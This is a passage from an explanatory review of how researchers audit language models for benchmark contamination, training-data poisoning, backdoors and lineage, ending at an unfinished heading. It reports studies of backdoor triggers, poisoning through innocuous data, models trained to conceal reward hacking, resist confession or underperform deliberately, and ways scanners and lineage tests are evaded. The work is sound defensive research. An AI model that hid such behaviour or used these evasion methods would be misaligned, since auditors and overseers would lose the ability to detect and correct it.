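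| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The test missed every benchmark that appeared only once in the training data. In a further experiment, it began to detect some at two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the detection threshold at around four copies.

The test also fails if the model learned the questions in another order, or in scattered or reworded form, because it then has no published order to memorize. It can give a false alarm if the published order is not arbitrary. A file may number its questions or group near-duplicates, and any competent model will then assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. Their negative control, BioMedLM, was trained only on biomedical papers and showed no significant preference for the published order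 on the seven other benchmarks they tested.

On those seven benchmarks, Oren and colleagues found only one suspicious result among four general-purpose models. Mistral-7B had a p-value of 0.001 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. But testing five models on seven benchmarks meant running 35 tests. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0014, so the result is borderline. They present it as a reason to look further, not as proof.

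### Pooling many documents

The ordering test uses a whole benchmark because one question would provide too little evidence. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference in general works on language models only when an auditor pools many documents. If each document gives a weak signal with independent random noise, the average over 100 documents has the same signal and a tenth of the noise.

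Banaei and colleagues' results support this. With the twin as the reference, pooling 20 documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990, and a test on 13 matched pairs had an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 5%. With the model's published earlier version as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs to achieve the same. These figures depend on the auditor having unseen documents of the same kind for comparison, which are often hard to find.

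Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three pooled tests on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. LLM Dataset Inference calculates several single-document scores for the suspect collection and for an unseen comparison set, then checks whether the suspect collection looks more familiar to the model. The second uses a language model to write the comparison set. The third, CoDeC, measures how a model's predictions change when it is first given other examples from the same collection. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct.

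LLM Dataset Inference worked well on random portions of the Pile but gave false positives on benchmarks. The training data of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models includes the practice questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not those from MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks as training data, at all three model sizes, when it used each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set. Only the three GSM8K results were correct. The practice and test questions probably differ in difficulty or style, the same problem Das and colleagues found with dates.

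The method that writes its own comparison set produced artificial examples that were easy to tell from real ones, because a benchmark-sized sample gave it too little text to imitate. With almost the full collections to learn from, it gave 23 correct results out of 32, up from 12 with the smaller sample. CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and held-out portions of the Pile, so it can suggest that a model has trained on similar material but can't show which portion the model saw.

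These tests can also miss contamination. LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect a set of medical exam questions in any of the seven medical models that had trained on it, so its clean results are hard to interpret. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's practice questions, because LLM Dataset Inference did not flag them and their CoDeC scores were low. But nobody knows how likely LLM Dataset Inference was to detect such training in Gemma 3. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes more generally that a valid p-value does not show how much contamination the test could have detected.

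### Whether extra context helps or hurts

Most of these tests can't be run on services that hide token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to black-box access in *Uncovering the Tells*.

One test gives a model the start of a document and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly. It then repeats the check with excerpts from three similar documents in the same collection placed before the text. If the collection is new to the model, the excerpts show its style and vocabulary and tend to correct wrong predictions. If the model has already learned the collection, the excerpts add little and may disrupt correct predictions.

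The score is the share of changed predictions that the extra context made worse:

*S* = (right to wrong) / (right to wrong + wrong to right).

In one of the paper's examples, 11 predictions got worse and 2 improved for a patent text from the Pile, so *S* = 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent from 2025, 1 got worse and 10 improved, so *S* = 1/11, or 0.09.

Only about 10% of predictions change, so an auditor who picks positions at random wastes most queries. Lau and colleagues choose up to 16 positions per document where the preceding few tokens also occur in the added excerpts, starting with the longest matches. At two queries per position, 100 documents need at most 3,200 queries. Their method needs about a third as many queries as random selection.

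The evaluation covered 11 open models whose training data is public. For whole datasets, the new test's mean AUC was 0.952. Three other black-box methods scored between 0.56 and 0.73, while CoDeC, which needs token probabilities, scored 0.961. For single documents, the new test's mean AUC was only 0.780. With each model's threshold set using the other models, the test detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of those nine were the same collection of 2025 patents.

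The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the seen ones, so the objection about dates applies here too. A program that read only the texts reached an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they controlled what the models saw. In one, they took GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming problems that a text classifier can distinguish from GSM8K perfectly, and fine-tuned copies of a small Pythia model on one, both or neither:

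| Fine-tuned on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The texts are the same in every row, so the differences between rows must come from training. In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 datasets, producing 56 versions. The mean AUC was 0.858. These experiments are good negative controls, although fine-tuning on a few small datasets leaves a stronger trace than one pass through a huge corpus. They show that the score can track exposure, but not how much of the 0.952 came from differences in date.

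Lau and colleagues then tried the test on five commercially served models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nobody outside the companies knows these models' full training data. The researchers used mathematics competition problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as negative controls, but could not rule out that the newest models had seen them.

The two Claude audits were unreliable. The test only works if a model continues a document, so the researchers placed the document's opening at the start of the model's reply. Without the extra excerpts, about 93% of the replies still addressed the user as an assistant would instead of continuing the text. The models predicted the correct next token at only about 1% of positions. Opus's score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems, which would normally suggest heavy contamination, came from three changed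 predictions in a single document.

The other three models did continue the text, but the results were unclear. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia text that it had very probably trained on, and 0.48 on the Reddit posts from 2026. Kimi scored 0.49 and 0.46. MMLU scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues suspect that strong models predict familiar text so well that the test finds few changed predictions to count. If so, the test will get weaker as models improve. Some companies have also stopped letting users write the start of a newer model's reply, so the test cannot be run on those models in its present form.

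### Accidental records in tokenizers

A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can preserve evidence that does not depend on the model's predictions. Developers commonly build one by starting with small units such as single letters and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Common words become single tokens, and any long, odd string in the vocabulary must also have been frequent in the sample. Many developers publish the vocabulary, so anyone can search it for such strings.

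In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. It is the name of a Reddit user who posted often in a forum where people count upwards together. Its presence in the vocabulary is strong evidence that the sample used to build the tokenizer included text from Reddit.

A vocabulary is weaker evidence about the training corpus than about the text it was built from, because the two may be different collections. GPT-3 models often could not repeat one name in their vocabulary when asked, and the usual explanation is that the name was rare or missing in the text they were later trained on. A vocabulary can therefore show that a developer once had certain material, though the model may have learned almost nothing from it.

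## Experiments that plant contamination and try to find it

Lin and colleagues knew that a standard DNA profile had missed HeLa cells because they had added the cells themselves. AI researchers can run the same kind of experiment. Outsiders rarely know what a deployed model was trained on, so when a test finds nothing, they cannot tell whether the model is clean or the test failed. Researchers who plant a fault know it is there, so they can measure how much contamination it takes to change a model and how often a test finds it.

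### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that number of tokens per parameter.

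The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents it worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The new result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share, so larger corpora offer little protection. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other backdoors. In one, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

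The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. It is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviour might need more documents. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which made a model switch languages, slowly weakened when they trained the model on more clean text. The study shows that a model can pick up a backdoor from very little text, but it does not show that a finished commercial model would still have it.

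### How many documents an auditor would have to read

If a share *p* of the documents in a corpus are poisoned, a random sample of *n* documents misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this probability has to fall to 5%, which requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If one document in ten million is poisoned, the auditor must read about 30 million. At one a minute, that would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

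A real corpus could require an even larger sample. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French and English models whose sources included an English web corpus of 6.5 billion documents. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, the share would be one in 26 million, and the sample would have to include 78 million documents.

Software can read that many documents. Godey and colleagues used a program that scored the quality of 20,000 documents a second. At that rate, it could score 78 million in about an hour and the whole corpus in about four days. But it read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it would have missed anything after that.

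Recognising the poisoned documents is the harder problem. A screening program that wrongly flagged only 0.02% of clean documents, about the same rate as NCBI's genome screen, would produce 1.3 million false flags in this corpus and at most 250 correct ones.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Someone who reads a contaminated document may see nothing wrong with it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and then had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German. Every request included the name Michael. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German.

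They then repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, which were written for users with other names or no name and without the German instruction. Adding the ordinary lists made the poisoned ones work, and the resulting model answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training could link German to either one, and it tends to link it to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without any hidden link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The team calls this a simplified hypothesis. It fits the finding that replacing all the clean lists with general instructions, which don't resemble the number lists, had no such effect.

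The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. The team fine-tuned a model on answers that cheat their grading criteria, under a prompt that asked for cheating. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (for example, harmful or hostile), compared with 4.3% before training. The figure rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples were cheating answers and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks.

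This seems to conflict with the 250-document study, in which clean data made little difference, but the two studies used different kinds of poison. The gibberish backdoor worked without any special clean data, while the number lists needed contrasting examples. The newer result also comes mostly from fine-tuning two small language models on data made for the purpose, and nobody has tested it in training from scratch.

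It still matters to an auditor, because a natural way to check a suspicious batch of data is to train a small model on it and see how the model behaves. That check would have found nothing in the number-list experiment. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### Leaked test questions

Planting also helps researchers study benchmark contamination, because accidental leaks are hard to interpret. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two generations of OLMo models for questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's. A second-generation model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the questions they found than on the rest.

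The leak may explain the higher score, but nine other models also did better on the same questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. Those models may have trained on the same web pages, or the questions may be easier.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, could separate these explanations because they used the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one was also trained on questions from five benchmarks. The developers had randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The clean model's score shows what the contaminated model would have scored without the contamination.

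Repeating the leaked questions increased the error in the contaminated model's score. On simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked, the score was typically off by 1.8 points when each leaked question had appeared once, 6.4 points when it had appeared 16 times, and 13.1 points when it had appeared 64 or 256 times.

The timing of contamination may matter too. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained a model on benchmark test questions in its final stage of training. The model matched the average score of Qwen2-7B, a competitor of similar size, only once the questions made up 16% of that stage's data. Even at 75%, with hundreds of passes through the questions, it did not get perfect scores. The researchers think the other training data kept it from just memorising the answers, whereas leaks early in training seem to allow complete memorisation. But in the experiment by Banaei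 and colleagues, the trace of documents inserted early faded as training went on, so the effect of timing is not simple.

The contaminated model also improved on some benchmarks that had not leaked. Its score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%. A model trained on test questions can evidently learn something that helps it answer new ones, so the gain on a leaked benchmark may not all be memorisation.

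The figures from both studies are for models with about 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether larger models gain more from the same leak.

Quality filtering can make a leak worse. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among about 100,000 web documents and ran four quality filters on the whole set. The filter used for the second-generation OLMo data placed every planted question from MMLU and GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data. The researchers' own filter did not favour them much. The experiment used only 35 questions, so it gives just a rough idea of the risk, but filtering is a plausible reason why the leak grew between the two OLMo generations.

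### Spiking the training data

Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant test questions in real training runs too, which they call spiking. A developer randomly chooses some questions to insert at known rates and keeps others out. After training, the developer calculates a membership score for the questions in both groups. Comparing the groups lets the developer convert a score into the probability that a question was in the training data, and use that to correct the model's benchmark result.

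Their most reliable correction also uses a second model to estimate how likely a clean model would have been to answer each question correctly. Let *m* be the probability that a question leaked and *c* the estimated chance that a clean model would get it right. Let *y* be 1 if the tested model got it right and 0 if it did not. The question then counts as

*mc* + (1 − *m*)*y*.

If the model correctly answers a question that probably leaked (*m* = 0.8) and is fairly hard (*c* = 0.4), the answer counts for 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 points instead of 1.

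The table shows the MMLU results when the leaked questions were selected at random. The second column is the AUC of the membership score.

| Copies of each leaked question | AUC | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 16 | 0.79 | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 64 or 256 | 1.00 | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

Questions that appeared only once are almost impossible to detect, but they also do little damage. The correction gives slightly worse results for these questions and much better results for those that appeared more than once.

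The correction works less well when the leaked questions are not a random selection. When only the hardest questions leaked, in many copies, the correction reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4. When only the easiest leaked, the uncorrected error was only 0.5 points, because the model would have got most of them right anyway, and the correction raised it to 11.2. A developer who does not know which questions leaked cannot be sure that the correction helps.

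Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the membership score, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked about as well, but estimating how hard the questions are took several hundred examples. The experiments covered only exact copies, so they don't show how well the correction would work for reworded questions. The developer also has to plant the questions before training, so spiking cannot correct the scores of models that already exist.

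### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind exercise with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access, but in another 2025 exercise, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

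Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built one for an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

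The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool generated many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

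Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than this, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. It led models to admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The investigator often made poor use of good evidence, so these results do not show that access to a model's internals is useless. The investigator also had no access to the training data, which may have helped the human teams.

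How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

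All 56 models contained something planted, so these figures do not measure how often the investigator would report contamination in a clean model. With ten guesses per audit, it would almost certainly produce some false positives.

### Scanning open models for backdoors

An investigator who questions a backdoored model is unlikely to use its trigger by chance. In 2024 Anthropic reported that simple classifiers could predict from a backdoored model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But the warning signs appear only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an investigator still has to find the trigger first.

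A scanner from Microsoft tries to get the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output. It then places each one before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger:

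- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes less varied.
- The output differs sharply from what the model normally writes.

The scanner doesn't need an exact match, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

AI News (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. Even with a true false positive rate of 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms in 13 models. Routine scanning of a site like Hugging Face would require a very low rate. At 1%, the scanner would wrongly flag more than 18,000 of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues mapped.

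Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors with a fixed response. The scanner is less effective when a trigger leads to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code.

A later experiment suggests another weakness, that Microsoft's scanner may miss a backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a set phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the model, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The scanner can only test strings that the model produces, but the researchers did not run the full version, which tries many more settings than they did.

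Another method, from Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), looks for statistical traces of the trigger in the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It did worse on eight models that Khilar had trained to resist it. Some parts of their weights still pointed to the trigger, but the method's overall ranking no longer put it first. A high detection rate on ordinary backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will catch an attacker who knows how it works.

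### From planted faults to unknown ones

The longest test of how well such methods generalise was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted programs for detecting backdoors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen, some with new kinds of trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the detectors easily became too specialised in their training examples. Many worked well on a new model design but were very sensitive to details such as the settings used in training. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models until their makers substantially reworked them.

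Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these could behave like planted triggers. An auditor might want to know about such a fault whatever its cause, but it would not show that anyone had poisoned the model. Weight analysis was much less effective on large, complex models, and the programme covered only models with up to about seven billion parameters. Current commercial models are probably much larger.

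Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they added each behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small and fairly recognisable part of what the model has learned. A fault picked up gradually from web text could be spread more widely through the model.

A test's failure to find planted faults is more informative than its success. If a test misses a fault that its own designers planted, a clean result on an unknown model means little. Finding the fault shows only that the test can detect faults of that kind, planted in that way, so its detection rate is best treated as an optimistic estimate for other faults.

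Planting the fault earlier makes the experiment more realistic. Godey and colleagues put harmless triggers into the main training data of all their models, then published the models for others to study. One trigger is a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the 8-billion-parameter model recognises this phrase. Recognition is spread over about ten attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. A scan for a single faulty component could therefore easily miss the trigger. The researchers in that study also knew the trigger before they began, which an auditor of an unknown model would not.

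## Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor who finds a backdoor or leaked test questions in a base model also needs to know which other models developers built from it. The auditor can then check those models for the same fault, which they may or may not have inherited. Records of descent are often missing or unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, and that nobody verifies the optional field where developers can name a parent model. It cites earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models.

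Lineage tests examine the models themselves for evidence of descent, much as a DNA profile can link a cell culture to a donor regardless of the label on the flask.

### Traces of copying

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them very little. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of Nous-Hermes, a version fine-tuned from it. Identical weights would score 1, and unrelated models score close to 0.

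Pruning shrinks a model by removing some of its layers or units. Those that remain still resemble the parent's, but their positions change.

Merging combines several models, usually by averaging their weights in set proportions. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.30 in the other and 0.23 in the merged model, the mix is 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second. Bin Adil and Aamir look for the mix that best fits about half a million sampled weights. For Monarch-7B, a merged model whose maker had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the method can only divide a model among the candidates it is given. When they left out the true parent of a related model, the method assigned 44% to a grandparent.

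Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from its own random weights, nothing links its weights to the teacher's, so a test can detect the descent only from the student's behaviour.

### Matching hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that use the weights of both models. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. Two models with different starting weights therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

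Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to different patterns in the text. Their numbering is arbitrary, so unit 1 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 1 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning leaves the numbering alone, so unit 1 in the child still resembles unit 1 in the parent. The test uses this in four steps:

1. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
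2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the numbers of the paired units.
4. Convert this to a p-value for each layer, and combine the layers.

In a layer with four units, units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a fine-tuned copy would match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the original, giving a correlation of 1. The same units of an unrelated model might match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, giving a correlation of 0. With thousands of units, even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance.

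Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. The 69 related pairs all had extremely small p-values. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B, along with a measure of how much the models' predictions differed:

| Model | Descended from Llama 2? | p-value from weights | Difference in predictions (log scale, higher = less alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
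| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

Llemma was easy to identify as a descendant of Llama 2 even after further training on 750 billion tokens. Comparing the models' predictions would have been misleading, because the two unrelated models behaved more like Llama 2 than its descendants did.

The p-values are exact, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs. But anyone can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which changes their order so that it no longer matches the parent's but leaves the model's behavior the same. *FNF* (2026) points out that rescaling the weights can also defeat simple weight comparisons without changing the model's outputs.

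Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In these models each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The researchers pair the two models' units using one set, pair them again using the other, and check whether the pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost as evenly as true p-values would be. It still detected descent after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare single layers, and it identified which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B. The test can't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent.

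### Very small p-values

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the lists of numbers that two models use to represent the tokens they share. They look for the reordering of one model's *n* dimensions that best aligns it with the other, and give the alignment a score, *c*. For unrelated models, the p-value is at most roughly

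*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2).

The factor *n*! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. To test the method on a hard case, they gave a small Qwen model with 896 dimensions a new tokenizer and blank token representations, then continued its training. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, below the threshold of about 102 for significance at this size. After 3.3 billion tokens, *c* was 179.6, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

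A p-value that small rules out coincidence, provided the null hypothesis describes unrelated models correctly. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is still much higher than the p-value, because a file may be mislabeled or the code may contain an error.

A test may fail to find a match only because it cannot handle the model's design. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B built it by copying layers of Mistral 7B, increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match and a difference in the number of layers. Zhang and Goldstein correctly identified SOLAR as the first 24 layers of Mistral followed by the last 24.

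### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only black-box access. The researchers send random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers repeat the count with control models known not to be the suspect's ancestors.

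The null hypothesis for each control is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The test reports descent only if all of these hypotheses are rejected after correcting for multiple tests.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. With 300 prompts, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 3.9 standard errors, which is highly significant.

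On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the reported relationships were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the real ones. More prompts helped it find more real relationships but also caused more false alarms. On the larger collection, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of real relationships it found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported ones that were correct from 95% to 92%. A significant result shows only that two models agree unusually often, and two medical models might do so because they learned from similar texts.

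The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. With four controls picked at random from the 57 available for the larger collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were correct. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, and so can a developer who knows about the test and alters the model's answers.

Newer methods address some of these problems. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares all the candidates together, because comparing them with controls one at a time tends to miss weak relationships. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the possible parent's token scores, then needs only text from the suspect. It assumes nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test.

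### The order of the training data

Models tend to retain examples from late in training better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test lineage. A developer who has kept the order of its training examples measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of them. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, it should predict the later examples slightly better than the earlier ones.

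The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model would favour later examples only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts. The p-value is therefore exact, as in Oren's test of question order.

The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With correlation *r* and *n* examples, the test statistic is about *r*√*n*. If the correlation is 0.01, 10,000 examples give a statistic of about 1, which could easily arise by chance, but a million examples give about 10, which is overwhelming evidence.

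Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone could therefore evade the test by damaging a model, but might not want to use the model afterward. The test works best with token probabilities, although the researchers also got low p-values when they estimated those probabilities from the suspect model's text output.

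The test also showed that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works, was mislabeled. According to its documentation, its training data contained no duplicates, but its predictions followed the order of the training data for the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Few outsiders could run this test on a commercial model, because they would need the developer's training data and its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could release the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

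### Family trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations. Prompts take the place of genes, and the possible continuations take the place of alleles. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of each continuation from two models, their similarity is

*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²),

summed over all prompts and continuations. Suppose one model completes a prompt with "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, while another is equally divided between "cat" and "cow". *S* is then 0.25 / √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. The distance between the models is −ln *S*, about 0.69. A standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

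Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts and sampled each 32 times, for 4,096 short queries per model. They correctly reconstructed the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B. In a larger study of 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clear groups. But OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models were mixed together, probably because their developers had trained them on similar web text.

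The method was designed for species whose common ancestors are extinct. A parent model is often still in use, and the algorithm places that model at the end of a branch, beside its own descendants. Chat services also add hidden text to prompts, which changes the continuations. PhyloLM is useful for exploring a large group of models, but it is weak evidence in a dispute about two of them because it has no null hypothesis or false positive rate.

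### An equivalent of population frequencies

Geneticists can calculate how often unrelated people share an STR profile because they have measured how common each allele is. Some lineage tests for AI models don't need such measurements because they rely on randomness in training. Zhu and colleagues use the random starting weights, and Kuditipudi and colleagues use the random order of the training data, to calculate the chance of a coincidental match. Zhu and colleagues can also combine evidence from different layers, as geneticists do with independent loci, because the units in each layer are numbered arbitrarily and independently of the other layers.

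Tests based on similar answers or weight patterns require a baseline for how alike unrelated models usually are. Bin Adil and Aamir offer the nearest equivalent to population frequencies. Their tool reports each score alongside the scores of unrelated pairs in a database of 37 base models. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in their main test and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs.

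That is far less data than geneticists have. Finding no errors in 107 pairs would be compatible with a true false positive rate of almost 3% even if the pairs were independent, and they are not, because many share a model. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the tool's probabilities on artificial examples and advise against relying on the exact values. The rate of coincidental matches can also change. Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that models of different origin now often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, which would raise that rate for outputs.

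### Pangu and Qwen

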